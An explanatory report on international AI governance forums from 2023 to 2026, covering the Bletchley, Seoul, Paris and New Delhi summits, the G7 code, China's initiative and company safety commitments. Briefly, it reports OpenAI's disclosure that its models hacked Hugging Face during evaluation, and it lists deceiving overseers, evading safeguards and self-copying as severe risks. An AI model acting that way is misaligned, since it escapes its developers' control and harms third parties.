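# International forums for AI governance: Britain's summits, US-led initiatives, BRICS and China's participation

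## What an AI governance forum is, and which ones existed before 2023

An AI governance forum is any standing or repeated setting in which governments discuss artificial intelligence (AI) or try to agree on how to handle it. Some are summits called by a host country, some are committees inside older organizations, and some are occasional meetings between officials of two governments. Governments have created many since 2023. Between mid-June and late July 2026 alone, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met AI executives over lunch in Évian, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI in Washington, the 193 members of the United Nations convened in Geneva, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a new AI organization in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

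These meetings form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of institutions that overlap on one subject and have no authority over one another. In 2024, a UN advisory body found hundreds of AI guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but no comprehensive global framework to coordinate them (cited in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A regime complex leaves room for forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the result one wants. A government that wants cheaper access to AI models might raise the matter at the UN, where developing countries hold most of the votes, while one that wants tighter control over chip exports would rather raise it among a few allies.

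In an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). In December, some agencies still wrote "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Elsewhere, superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a federal document from late 2026 the term may refer to ordinary AI, such as a program that sorts mail.

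### What governments want from a forum

Most of the forums opened since 2023 deal at least partly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, nearly all of them American or Chinese. According to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues repeat, the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%. But people use the models almost everywhere, and the harm they can do with them can cross borders just as easily. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter them, and no government can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

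An attack on Taiwan in July 2026 shows why it is difficult for one country to control the misuse of AI. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that over four days, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps on their own) mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records. The hackers had built their system from open-source agents. Taiwan's digital ministry found clear indications that the attack came from overseas. Experts suspected hackers from China, but neither the ministry nor Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the intrusion, would confirm an origin. Taiwan could lock the accounts and repair its systems, but it could not arrest an operator abroad or withdraw software that anybody can download, and nothing it did at home would protect the next country attacked. In November,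 *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, described how one operator had used 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services.

Governments differ in the help they want from forums on problems like this. Some want shared evidence. Officials know little about how the leading developers manage risk internally beyond what the companies choose to publish, a complaint raised repeatedly in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize. A scientific panel or joint report gives ministries without their own experts a starting point.

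A related aim is to agree on common tests for AI models. Several countries have set up AI safety institutes (some since renamed), which are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. If two institutes measure the same model in different ways, neither can make much use of the other's result.

Governments also want to be warned of serious AI incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, while it was evaluating its models, they had hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used online repository of AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes the announcement, which the company's chief executive posted on social media. Governments would rather not depend on a company's post for such news, and some want an incident channel, an agreed line through which one government warns another. Incident reports also need common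 definitions. Participants in the July discussion worried that different reporting methods would make incidents hard to compare across places.

Setting rules is the most ambitious task a forum can take on. A country that restricts its own developers has an interest in other countries doing the same, because otherwise the work may move abroad.

Many governments, however, attend these forums mainly to gain access to AI. Diplomats call much of this capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. Before the UN's Geneva meeting, the organizers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others, including companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. Rich countries worry about access too. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni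 and Pawlak, 2026) urges the European Union to reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models.

### Six kinds of forum

Forums differ in who may join, how members agree on a text, and whether that text is legally binding, meaning that a state that breaks it breaks the law. Most international texts on AI are political commitments instead, and a state that ignores one risks, at most, damage to its reputation.

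An open summit has no membership. The host government draws up a guest list, drafts a declaration and negotiates the wording with other governments, often before the summit begins. According to Natorski, more than 2,000 delegates attended the 2023 summit in The Hague on military uses of AI, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint commitment beforehand. States join by endorsing the declaration, which has no legal force. They can attend and still refuse to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025.

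A club of like-minded states begins with a few governments that already agree on much. They write a text, normally by consensus (nobody objects strongly enough to block it), and then invite others to sign or join. The 2023 American declaration on military AI grew this way from 47 endorsing states to 58 by the end of 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, has a founding treaty but works like a club on AI. It can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not binding, though adherents are expected to do their best to follow them. It chose a Recommendation for AI, and non-members may adhere to it.

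Blocs have a fixed membership and an agenda far wider than AI. They include the European Union, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A newcomer needs the agreement of the existing members and, for a regional bloc, must be in the region. Leaders or ministers usually settle texts by consensus and tend to produce guidance. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI ethics, for example, leaves every member's national law in place. The European Union is the main exception because its members and its parliament can pass binding law, as they did with the AI Act. The G20 group of large economies also has a fixed membership and works by consensus, but it is only loosely a bloc because it includes both the United States and China.

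States create a treaty organization, or a treaty within an existing one, by signing an agreement and then ratifying it through the approval process their own constitutions require. Signing shows intent, but a state is bound only once it ratifies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, used this process to produce a convention on AI in 2024. Its 46 members negotiated the text with the European Union, observer states including the United States, Canada and Japan, and six other countries, including Australia and Uruguay. Any state may seek to join. Experts, companies and civil society groups helped with the preparatory work, but the governments excluded them from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want its negotiating positions made public.

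Every UN member automatically has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly, which adopts many resolutions without a vote and the rest by majority. Its resolutions on AI are not binding. In 2024 it adopted one promoted by the United States and another promoted by China, both without a vote. Small delegations have less influence because they cannot follow every negotiation. The UN's specialized agencies have separate memberships, so a state can leave one while staying in the UN. The United States will leave UNESCO, the educational, scientific and cultural agency, at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

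A bilateral channel needs only two governments, and either can close it. They may publish a joint text, separate accounts that differ slightly, or nothing. Their agreements are legally binding only if they make them treaties. Track-two dialogues take place alongside official talks and sometimes replace them. In these dialogues, scholars, scientists or former officials talk without speaking for their governments. They can say things that serving diplomats cannot, but they have no authority to make commitments on anyone's behalf.

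Companies, academics and campaign groups now attend nearly all of these forums except the bilateral ones. Natorski's study of the negotiations up to mid-2025 found that they mostly contribute early and informally, by advising, commenting and sometimes writing a first draft. Governments set the agenda, decide the final wording and remain responsible for carrying it out.

### The position before 2023

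The OECD wrote the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It convened more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OECD member governments then turned the experts' paper into the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has five principles for anyone who builds or runs AI systems, on subjects such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations for governments, on subjects such as research funding and retraining workers. An OECD government representative told Natorski that the South Korean chairman had steered the talks toward a framework the United States could accept. The OECD counted 42 countries supporting the principles in May 2019, and there were 47 adherents by 2024.

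China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which took up the OECD's AI principles within weeks. On 8 and 9 June 2019, G20 trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD text to the G20 ministerial statement (2019), marking them as non-binding. At the end of the month, the heads of government met in Osaka and welcomed the principles in the G20 leaders' declaration (2019). The ministers were concerned about privacy, security, ethical questions, changes in the labor market and new digital divides. They did not single out the most capable models.

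A year later fourteen countries and the European Union founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France led it, and the other founders included the United States, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialization, and its secretariat was at the OECD in Paris. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the governments tied the work to human rights and "our shared democratic values". China did not join, and The Quint, an Indian news site, reported at the time that some observers saw the partnership as a way to counter China's growing influence. GPAI grew to 29 members, but its budget was uncertain and its mandate unclear. In 2024 its members integrated it more closely with the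 OECD's own AI work.

UNESCO brought in far more countries. On 25 November 2021, all 193 of its member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* describes as non-binding. The states rejected the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behavior) and mass surveillance, and UNESCO asked them to report regularly on their progress, according to UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Russia, Iran and several other governments had resisted during the negotiations, arguing that each state should regulate AI as it saw fit. The United States was not among the 193 because it was only an observer at UNESCO in 2021.

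### The main forums of 2023 to 2026

The table lists the forums by the year they began. "Yes" means a government has taken part in the forum or belongs to it, whether or not it signed every text.

| Forum | Convener | Begun | Type | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | Britain, then each host | 2023 | Open summit | Yes | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Japan, as G7 chair | 2023 | Club | Yes | No |
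| BRICS work on AI | BRICS members, under a rotating chair | 2023 | Bloc | No | Yes |
| US–China talks on AI | The two governments | 2024 | Bilateral channel | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Council of Europe | 2024 (text adopted) | Treaty organization | Helped to negotiate it | No |
| International network of AI safety institutes | United States | 2024 | Club | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | 2025 (first dialogue 2026) | Universal UN body | Yes, at working level | Yes |
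| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China | 2025 (agreement signed 2026) | Treaty organization | No | Yes |
| Pax Silica, on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals | United States | 2025 | Club | Yes | No |
| Manchester Compact, a proposed agreement on human control of AI | Britain, through the G20 | Proposed 2026, for 2027 | Bloc, loosely | G20 member | G20 member |

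## 2023: Britain's Bletchley summit, the G7 process and China's first proposal

On 7 June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. In *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK government argued that Britain was well placed to host because its AI sector ranked third in the world, behind the United States and China, and because the country could act faster now that it had left the European Union. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), Sunak also hoped for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research center similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

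At that point Sunak seems to have had a summit of allies in mind. He was about to meet President Biden in Washington, and his office said he would stress the importance of "likeminded allies and companies" building an international framework together. The announcement mentions China only as a country ranked ahead of Britain.

### The dispute over inviting China

In July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* (2023) reported a call for Britain to invite China, and in September the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that it had done so. He argued that Britain could not protect its public while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). The technology minister Paul Scully repeated the argument to Parliament in October. His written answer, *China: National Security* (2023), called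 the invitation a matter of national interest and gave biological and cyber attacks as examples of the misuse the government had in mind.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that it would not be safe to have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for the rest of the world. Matt Clifford, who was organizing the summit for Sunak, wrote in an article that PoliticsHome quoted that the conversation had to include countries "with whom we have profound differences".

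The objections came mostly from Sunak's own party. A week before the summit his predecessor, Liz Truss, published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, and reminded him that in 2020 Oliver Dowden, now his deputy prime minister, had ordered equipment from China's Huawei out of Britain's 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, called the decision "astonishing", The Independent reported. Sunak replied in a speech on 26 October that no AI strategy could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he was not certain the Chinese would come.

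The evidence that allied governments objected is weaker. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication that opposed inviting China, relayed reports that the European Union, the United States and Japan had all objected and that China might attend only on the sidelines. All three attended, and an American cabinet member shared the opening stage with the Chinese delegate. A writer at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government later presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent first.

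Under a compromise, China would join the talks on 1 November but not those on 2 November, which Britain reserved for like-minded countries. Dowden said on television that in some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join". On the first day Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening alongside the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The next day he was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph, and journalists assumed that Britain had shut him out.

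China's science ministry then told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day after all, according to *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). It is unclear which meeting this was. Sunak chaired a session for leaders while his ministers ran three roundtables, and Britain declined to comment on who took part. Reuters suggested several reasons for Britain's silence, including that Wu was junior to the others present and that China had not supported the day's agreement on testing.

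Chinese organizations attended too. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization.

### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November the delegations agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported it, so some news reports gave the number as 29. The countries from Europe and its neighborhood were Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Those from the Asia-Pacific region were Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea, and those from the Middle East were Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United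 Arab Emirates. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda supported it from Africa, and Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States from the Americas. Russia and South Africa are not on the list. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Declaration concentrates on frontier AI, a term it extends to some narrower systems that could do similar harm. The signatories warned that people might misuse such systems deliberately, or that developers might fail to keep them aligned with human intentions. They attributed these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Declaration also covers concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, but in less detail.

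They then committed, in broad terms, to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, and to develop their own national policies suited to those risks. These policies would include more transparency from developers, ways to measure and test models, and expertise within government. The countries would cooperate on them "as appropriate" while recognizing that national approaches might differ. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

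The Declaration has no legal force, sets no limit on what anyone may build and creates no institution, let alone the global regulator Sunak had hoped for in June. It calls for developers to test their models but does not require any government to check. It does not discuss military uses, open-weight models or the trade in chips. A government could honor nearly all of it without changing its policies, which probably helps explain why the United States and China both agreed to it 15 days after a new round of American chip restrictions.

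### The agreement on testing models

A smaller group went further on 2 November. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by Britain as chair, sets out the agreement and lists the participants. They included all of the G7 (Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan), three close partners (Australia, South Korea and Singapore) and the European Union. China did not take part, but neither did India, Brazil, Israel, the Gulf states or any African country. In all, 18 of the 28 countries behind the Declaration did not join. Alibaba and Tencent were also absent, but ten other companies took part: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

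It is unclear whether China refused to join or never had the chance. Its science ministry would not tell Reuters why it had not agreed to the proposal, and Dowden's remarks suggest that Britain did not want China to take part.

The governments recognized their growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. The tests would check for capabilities that threatened national security, public safety or society. The governments planned to work toward common methods and eventually standards, and to share results, when it was safe, with other countries where a model would be available.

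British ministers described this in firmer terms than the statement does. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says participants agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports Sunak's remark that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework" and notes that the agreement was non-binding. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but the statement gave no government the power to demand a model or block its release.

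Any such power would have to come from national law. A few days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order requiring certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Britain relied on cooperation. It launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's immediate task was to have tests ready for the models expected in 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris outlined the work of an American counterpart.

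### The scientific report

China did join the summit's other main project. On 2 November all the countries represented agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, and provided the secretariat. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio's team would summarize existing research instead of doing its own, cover only frontier AI, make no recommendations on policy or regulation, and publish before the next summit.

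Under Britain's plan, academics chosen for their expertise would help Bengio write the report. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partner countries would advise them. A ministerial roundtable on 2 November concluded that countries should nominate their own panel members, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). China is on the list of countries that agreed to support the report, so it could nominate someone on the same footing as the United States. The statement describes the panel's role as advice and does not mention any right to approve or veto the text.

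The panel was simpler to agree on than testing because a review of published research reveals nothing new, whereas a government that shares its test results may reveal weaknesses in its companies' models or its own methods for finding them. Carnegie saw the panel as a potential first step toward a permanent organization that would give governments scientific assessments of advanced AI.

### The G7's Hiroshima process

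The G7 had started before Britain. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, its leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and to hold discussions by the end of the year, as Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. Sunak had been in Hiroshima, and his government presented the Bletchley summit as building on the G7's discussions.

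On 7 September, the G7 (2023) ministers issued a statement that drew on an OECD survey of risks and listed ten possible principles for developers. By 30 October they had turned these into a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. The leaders welcomed both that day in the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit opened.

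The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains 11 actions. Ten closely follow the September list, and the other concerns training data, personal data and copyright. Under the code, developers should have insiders and independent outsiders test their systems at several stages, particularly before release. They should also publish reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do, protect trained parameters from theft and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content so people can recognize it. The code is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration about what to test for, which includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

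All of this is voluntary and applies to organizations, not states. The G7 governments called on developers to follow the code while the governments worked out more lasting rules, and promised to propose ways to monitor whether companies complied. According to *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the governments later combined the code with principles for everyone involved with AI, including users, in a wider policy framework.

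The G7 ministers wanted to cooperate with "like-minded partners", including developing countries, and tied the work to democracy and human rights. The Bletchley Declaration, which China had to be able to accept, mentions human rights but not democracy. According to the British summary, participants at Bletchley expected the G7 code to become a baseline for the leading developers, although most of the governments there had not helped write it.

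### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping announced China's proposal on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of overseas infrastructure and investment. BRICS had agreed in August to form an AI study group, but Xi's announcement was China's first full proposal for governing AI worldwide. The day before he announced it, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. China's foreign ministry published the English text as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the United Nations circulated it as an official document.

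The Initiative, a list of 11 proposals that China put forward alone, is predictably more pointed than the Declaration, which is a negotiated text. The table compares them on four subjects.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Countries may take different approaches according to national circumstances. The word "sovereignty" does not occur. | Anyone supplying AI abroad should respect the customer country's sovereignty and obey its laws. Nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system. |
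| Access to technology | Developing countries should get help with capacity-building. There is nothing on trade restrictions. | All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and developers should share it on open-source terms. China opposes "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". |
| Safety testing | Frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility to make their systems safe, including by testing them. Governments should develop metrics and tools. | There should be a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, with different management for each tier. There is no separate category for frontier models. |
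| United Nations | The text refers to the UN's development goals but gives the UN no role in governing AI. | China supports talks within the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI. |

The two texts are closest on safety. China wanted people to be able to review, monitor and trace AI systems, and AI to always remain "under human control", a firmer demand than any in the Declaration. It also asked states, especially the major powers, to be prudent with military AI, which the Declaration does not cover. Neither text specifies who would test models or what should happen when one fails.

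China's proposal and the Declaration differ most on access to technology. The proposal's objections to monopolies and coercive measures plainly fit the American chip controls, and its objection to exclusive groups could apply equally to the G7 process or the testing agreement. At Bletchley, Wu also defended the open release of models and insisted that every nation had a right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this second point as a reference to the chip controls when interviewed for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023). Wu's delegation also called for developing countries to have more of a say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China gave up none of these positions by accepting the Declaration, which does not address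 most of them.

### What participants believed they had settled

A week after the summit, the British government told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that governments representing most of the world's people and economic output had reached an initial understanding of frontier AI and its risks. It also reported a joint agreement to test models before and after release, but did not mention in that passage that only some of those governments had joined. Sunak told reporters that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he would never reach an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong".

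Several observers thought he had a point. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak seemed to have survived the controversy over China. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* concluded that the event had done some good overall, and argued that rules could not properly be called global unless China had signed them.

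Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that it would be a mistake to think the United States and China were "coming together on AI" when Washington had declared something close to economic war on China. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* criticized the lack of clear steps toward regulation. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was more hopeful. He noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons although they were not on good terms, and he thought it useful to have the summits alongside the G7 and direct US–China talks.

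The British summary lists ideas the participants meant to return to, such as turning voluntary commitments into law, requiring developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, and letting governments test models still in training. Participants disagreed about open-source models, which some saw as a danger and others as a help to innovation and safety research. South Korea agreed to co-host a short virtual summit within six months, and France offered to host the next in-person summit a year later.

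## 2024 to February 2026: the summits after Bletchley and the network of safety institutes

South Korea and Britain had planned the follow-up to Bletchley as a short virtual event, but only the leaders met online, on 21 May 2024. Ministers met in Seoul the next day. France hosted the third summit in February 2025 and India the fourth in February 2026. The summits' names roughly reflect how the subject changed, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit.

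### Seoul, May 2024

The hosts, Britain and South Korea, wanted to continue the work on safety and also to discuss innovation and how to share AI's benefits more equally, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired the leaders' session. Their technology ministers, Michelle Donelan and Lee Jong-ho, chaired the session in Seoul.

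Governments agreed to two main texts, with very different numbers of supporters. Both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the European Union supported the first, the Seoul Declaration. The same governments had made the testing agreement at Bletchley without China. They promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a subject the Bletchley Declaration had avoided, and backed the G7's code of conduct for developers. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they also proposed a network of AI safety institutes.

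Twenty-seven countries and the European Union supported the second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Most had also supported the Bletchley Declaration, though Mexico and New Zealand had not. Brazil, China and Ireland had supported the declaration but did not support the statement. Britain and the United States supported both Seoul texts, and China supported neither.

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the meeting in person and that China took part in the ministers' discussion of safety. It does not explain why China did not sign. The leaders' text refers to democratic values and the G7, which would have been hard for China to accept, but the ministers' text mentions neither.

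The ministers were more specific about severe risks than the Bletchley signatories had been. They said a model could pose a severe risk if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which such a capability would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Donelan said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would decide together where risks became severe.

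### The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them. Ten were North American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The others were Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, the model developer Zhipu AI.

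Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. The framework would state the level at which a severe risk, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that level. If the company could not stay below it, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would set these limits themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and publish them before the Paris summit.

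No government took responsibility for checking whether a company had set its limits in the right place or kept to them. Yoshua Bengio, leading the scientific report begun at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, wanted companies' thresholds to be compatible, so that a model one developer considered too dangerous would not be considered acceptable by another.

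Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Two were American, Nvidia and Magic, and two were Chinese, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to 20, three of them Chinese. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both attended Bletchley, were not among the 20.

In early 2025, six signatories had not yet published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models. The six included all three Chinese companies, but also Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarized its existing practices. By the end of the year, enough had been published for *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) to score twelve developers' frameworks in detail. The study also notes that legislation now uses such frameworks as a point of reference. This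 is probably the Seoul summit's most durable result, since a voluntary document can acquire legal weight once a law refers to it.

### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron wanted a broader event that would also be good for French business. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised a shift "from science fiction to reality", with 50 projects on show that used AI for goals such as development. The organizers had consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, and reported that people around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI. France also used the summit to attract investors, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

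France and India co-chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February. Its main text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada published an English version with the same list. Other accounts give totals between 57 and 61. The list includes China but not Britain, the United States or four other countries that had supported the Bletchley Declaration: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

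Most of the text concerns access, sustainability and the economy. The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid concentration in the AI market and help developing countries build AI capacity. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. There were also plans for an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and for a network to study AI's effects on jobs.

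The paragraph on safety is short. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of human control, or include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

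#### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

On the day, Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office told reporters that the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* also quotes a spokesman denying that Britain was following Washington: "This isn't about the US." In July a government minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), explained the decision in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Unlike Starmer's office, she did not give opportunity as a reason for refusing. She also noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

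Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, wrote that it had declined to give its reasons. The best available guide to those reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about safety, and then said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity". Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), shows him warning that excessive regulation could kill the industry and objecting to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He did want some international rules, provided they encouraged AI instead of strangling it.

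The Paris text would not have regulated anybody, so the speech does not fully explain the American refusal. But the text did favor limits on market concentration and a new UN dialogue on governing AI, and neither is likely to have appealed to an administration that wanted American technology to be the world's standard. A source close to the organizers told PYMNTS that they had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation.

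The two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons. Britain said the text did too little about security, while Vance complained that governments were already too cautious about AI. Starmer's denial is plausible, because the July letter repeats the objection about security and the text does say little about it. It is harder to tell whether Britain would still have refused if the United States had signed.

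China had less to object to, because the signatories supported open AI models that complied with each country's own rules, capacity-building for developing countries and a role for the UN, all of which Xi Jinping had asked for in his 2023 Initiative. They also listed the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, among the next steps. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries on AI security. British politicians had argued over whether to let China attend the Bletchley summit, but fifteen months later China signed this agreement without Britain or the United States.

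### New Delhi, February 2026

India wanted its summit to be about the benefits of AI and who would receive them. In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the five-day event was the first in the series held in the Global South. The headline credited the summit with a $200 billion boost. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) opens with a Sanskrit phrase that means welfare and happiness for all, and the participants declared that AI would fulfill its promise only if humanity shared its benefits.

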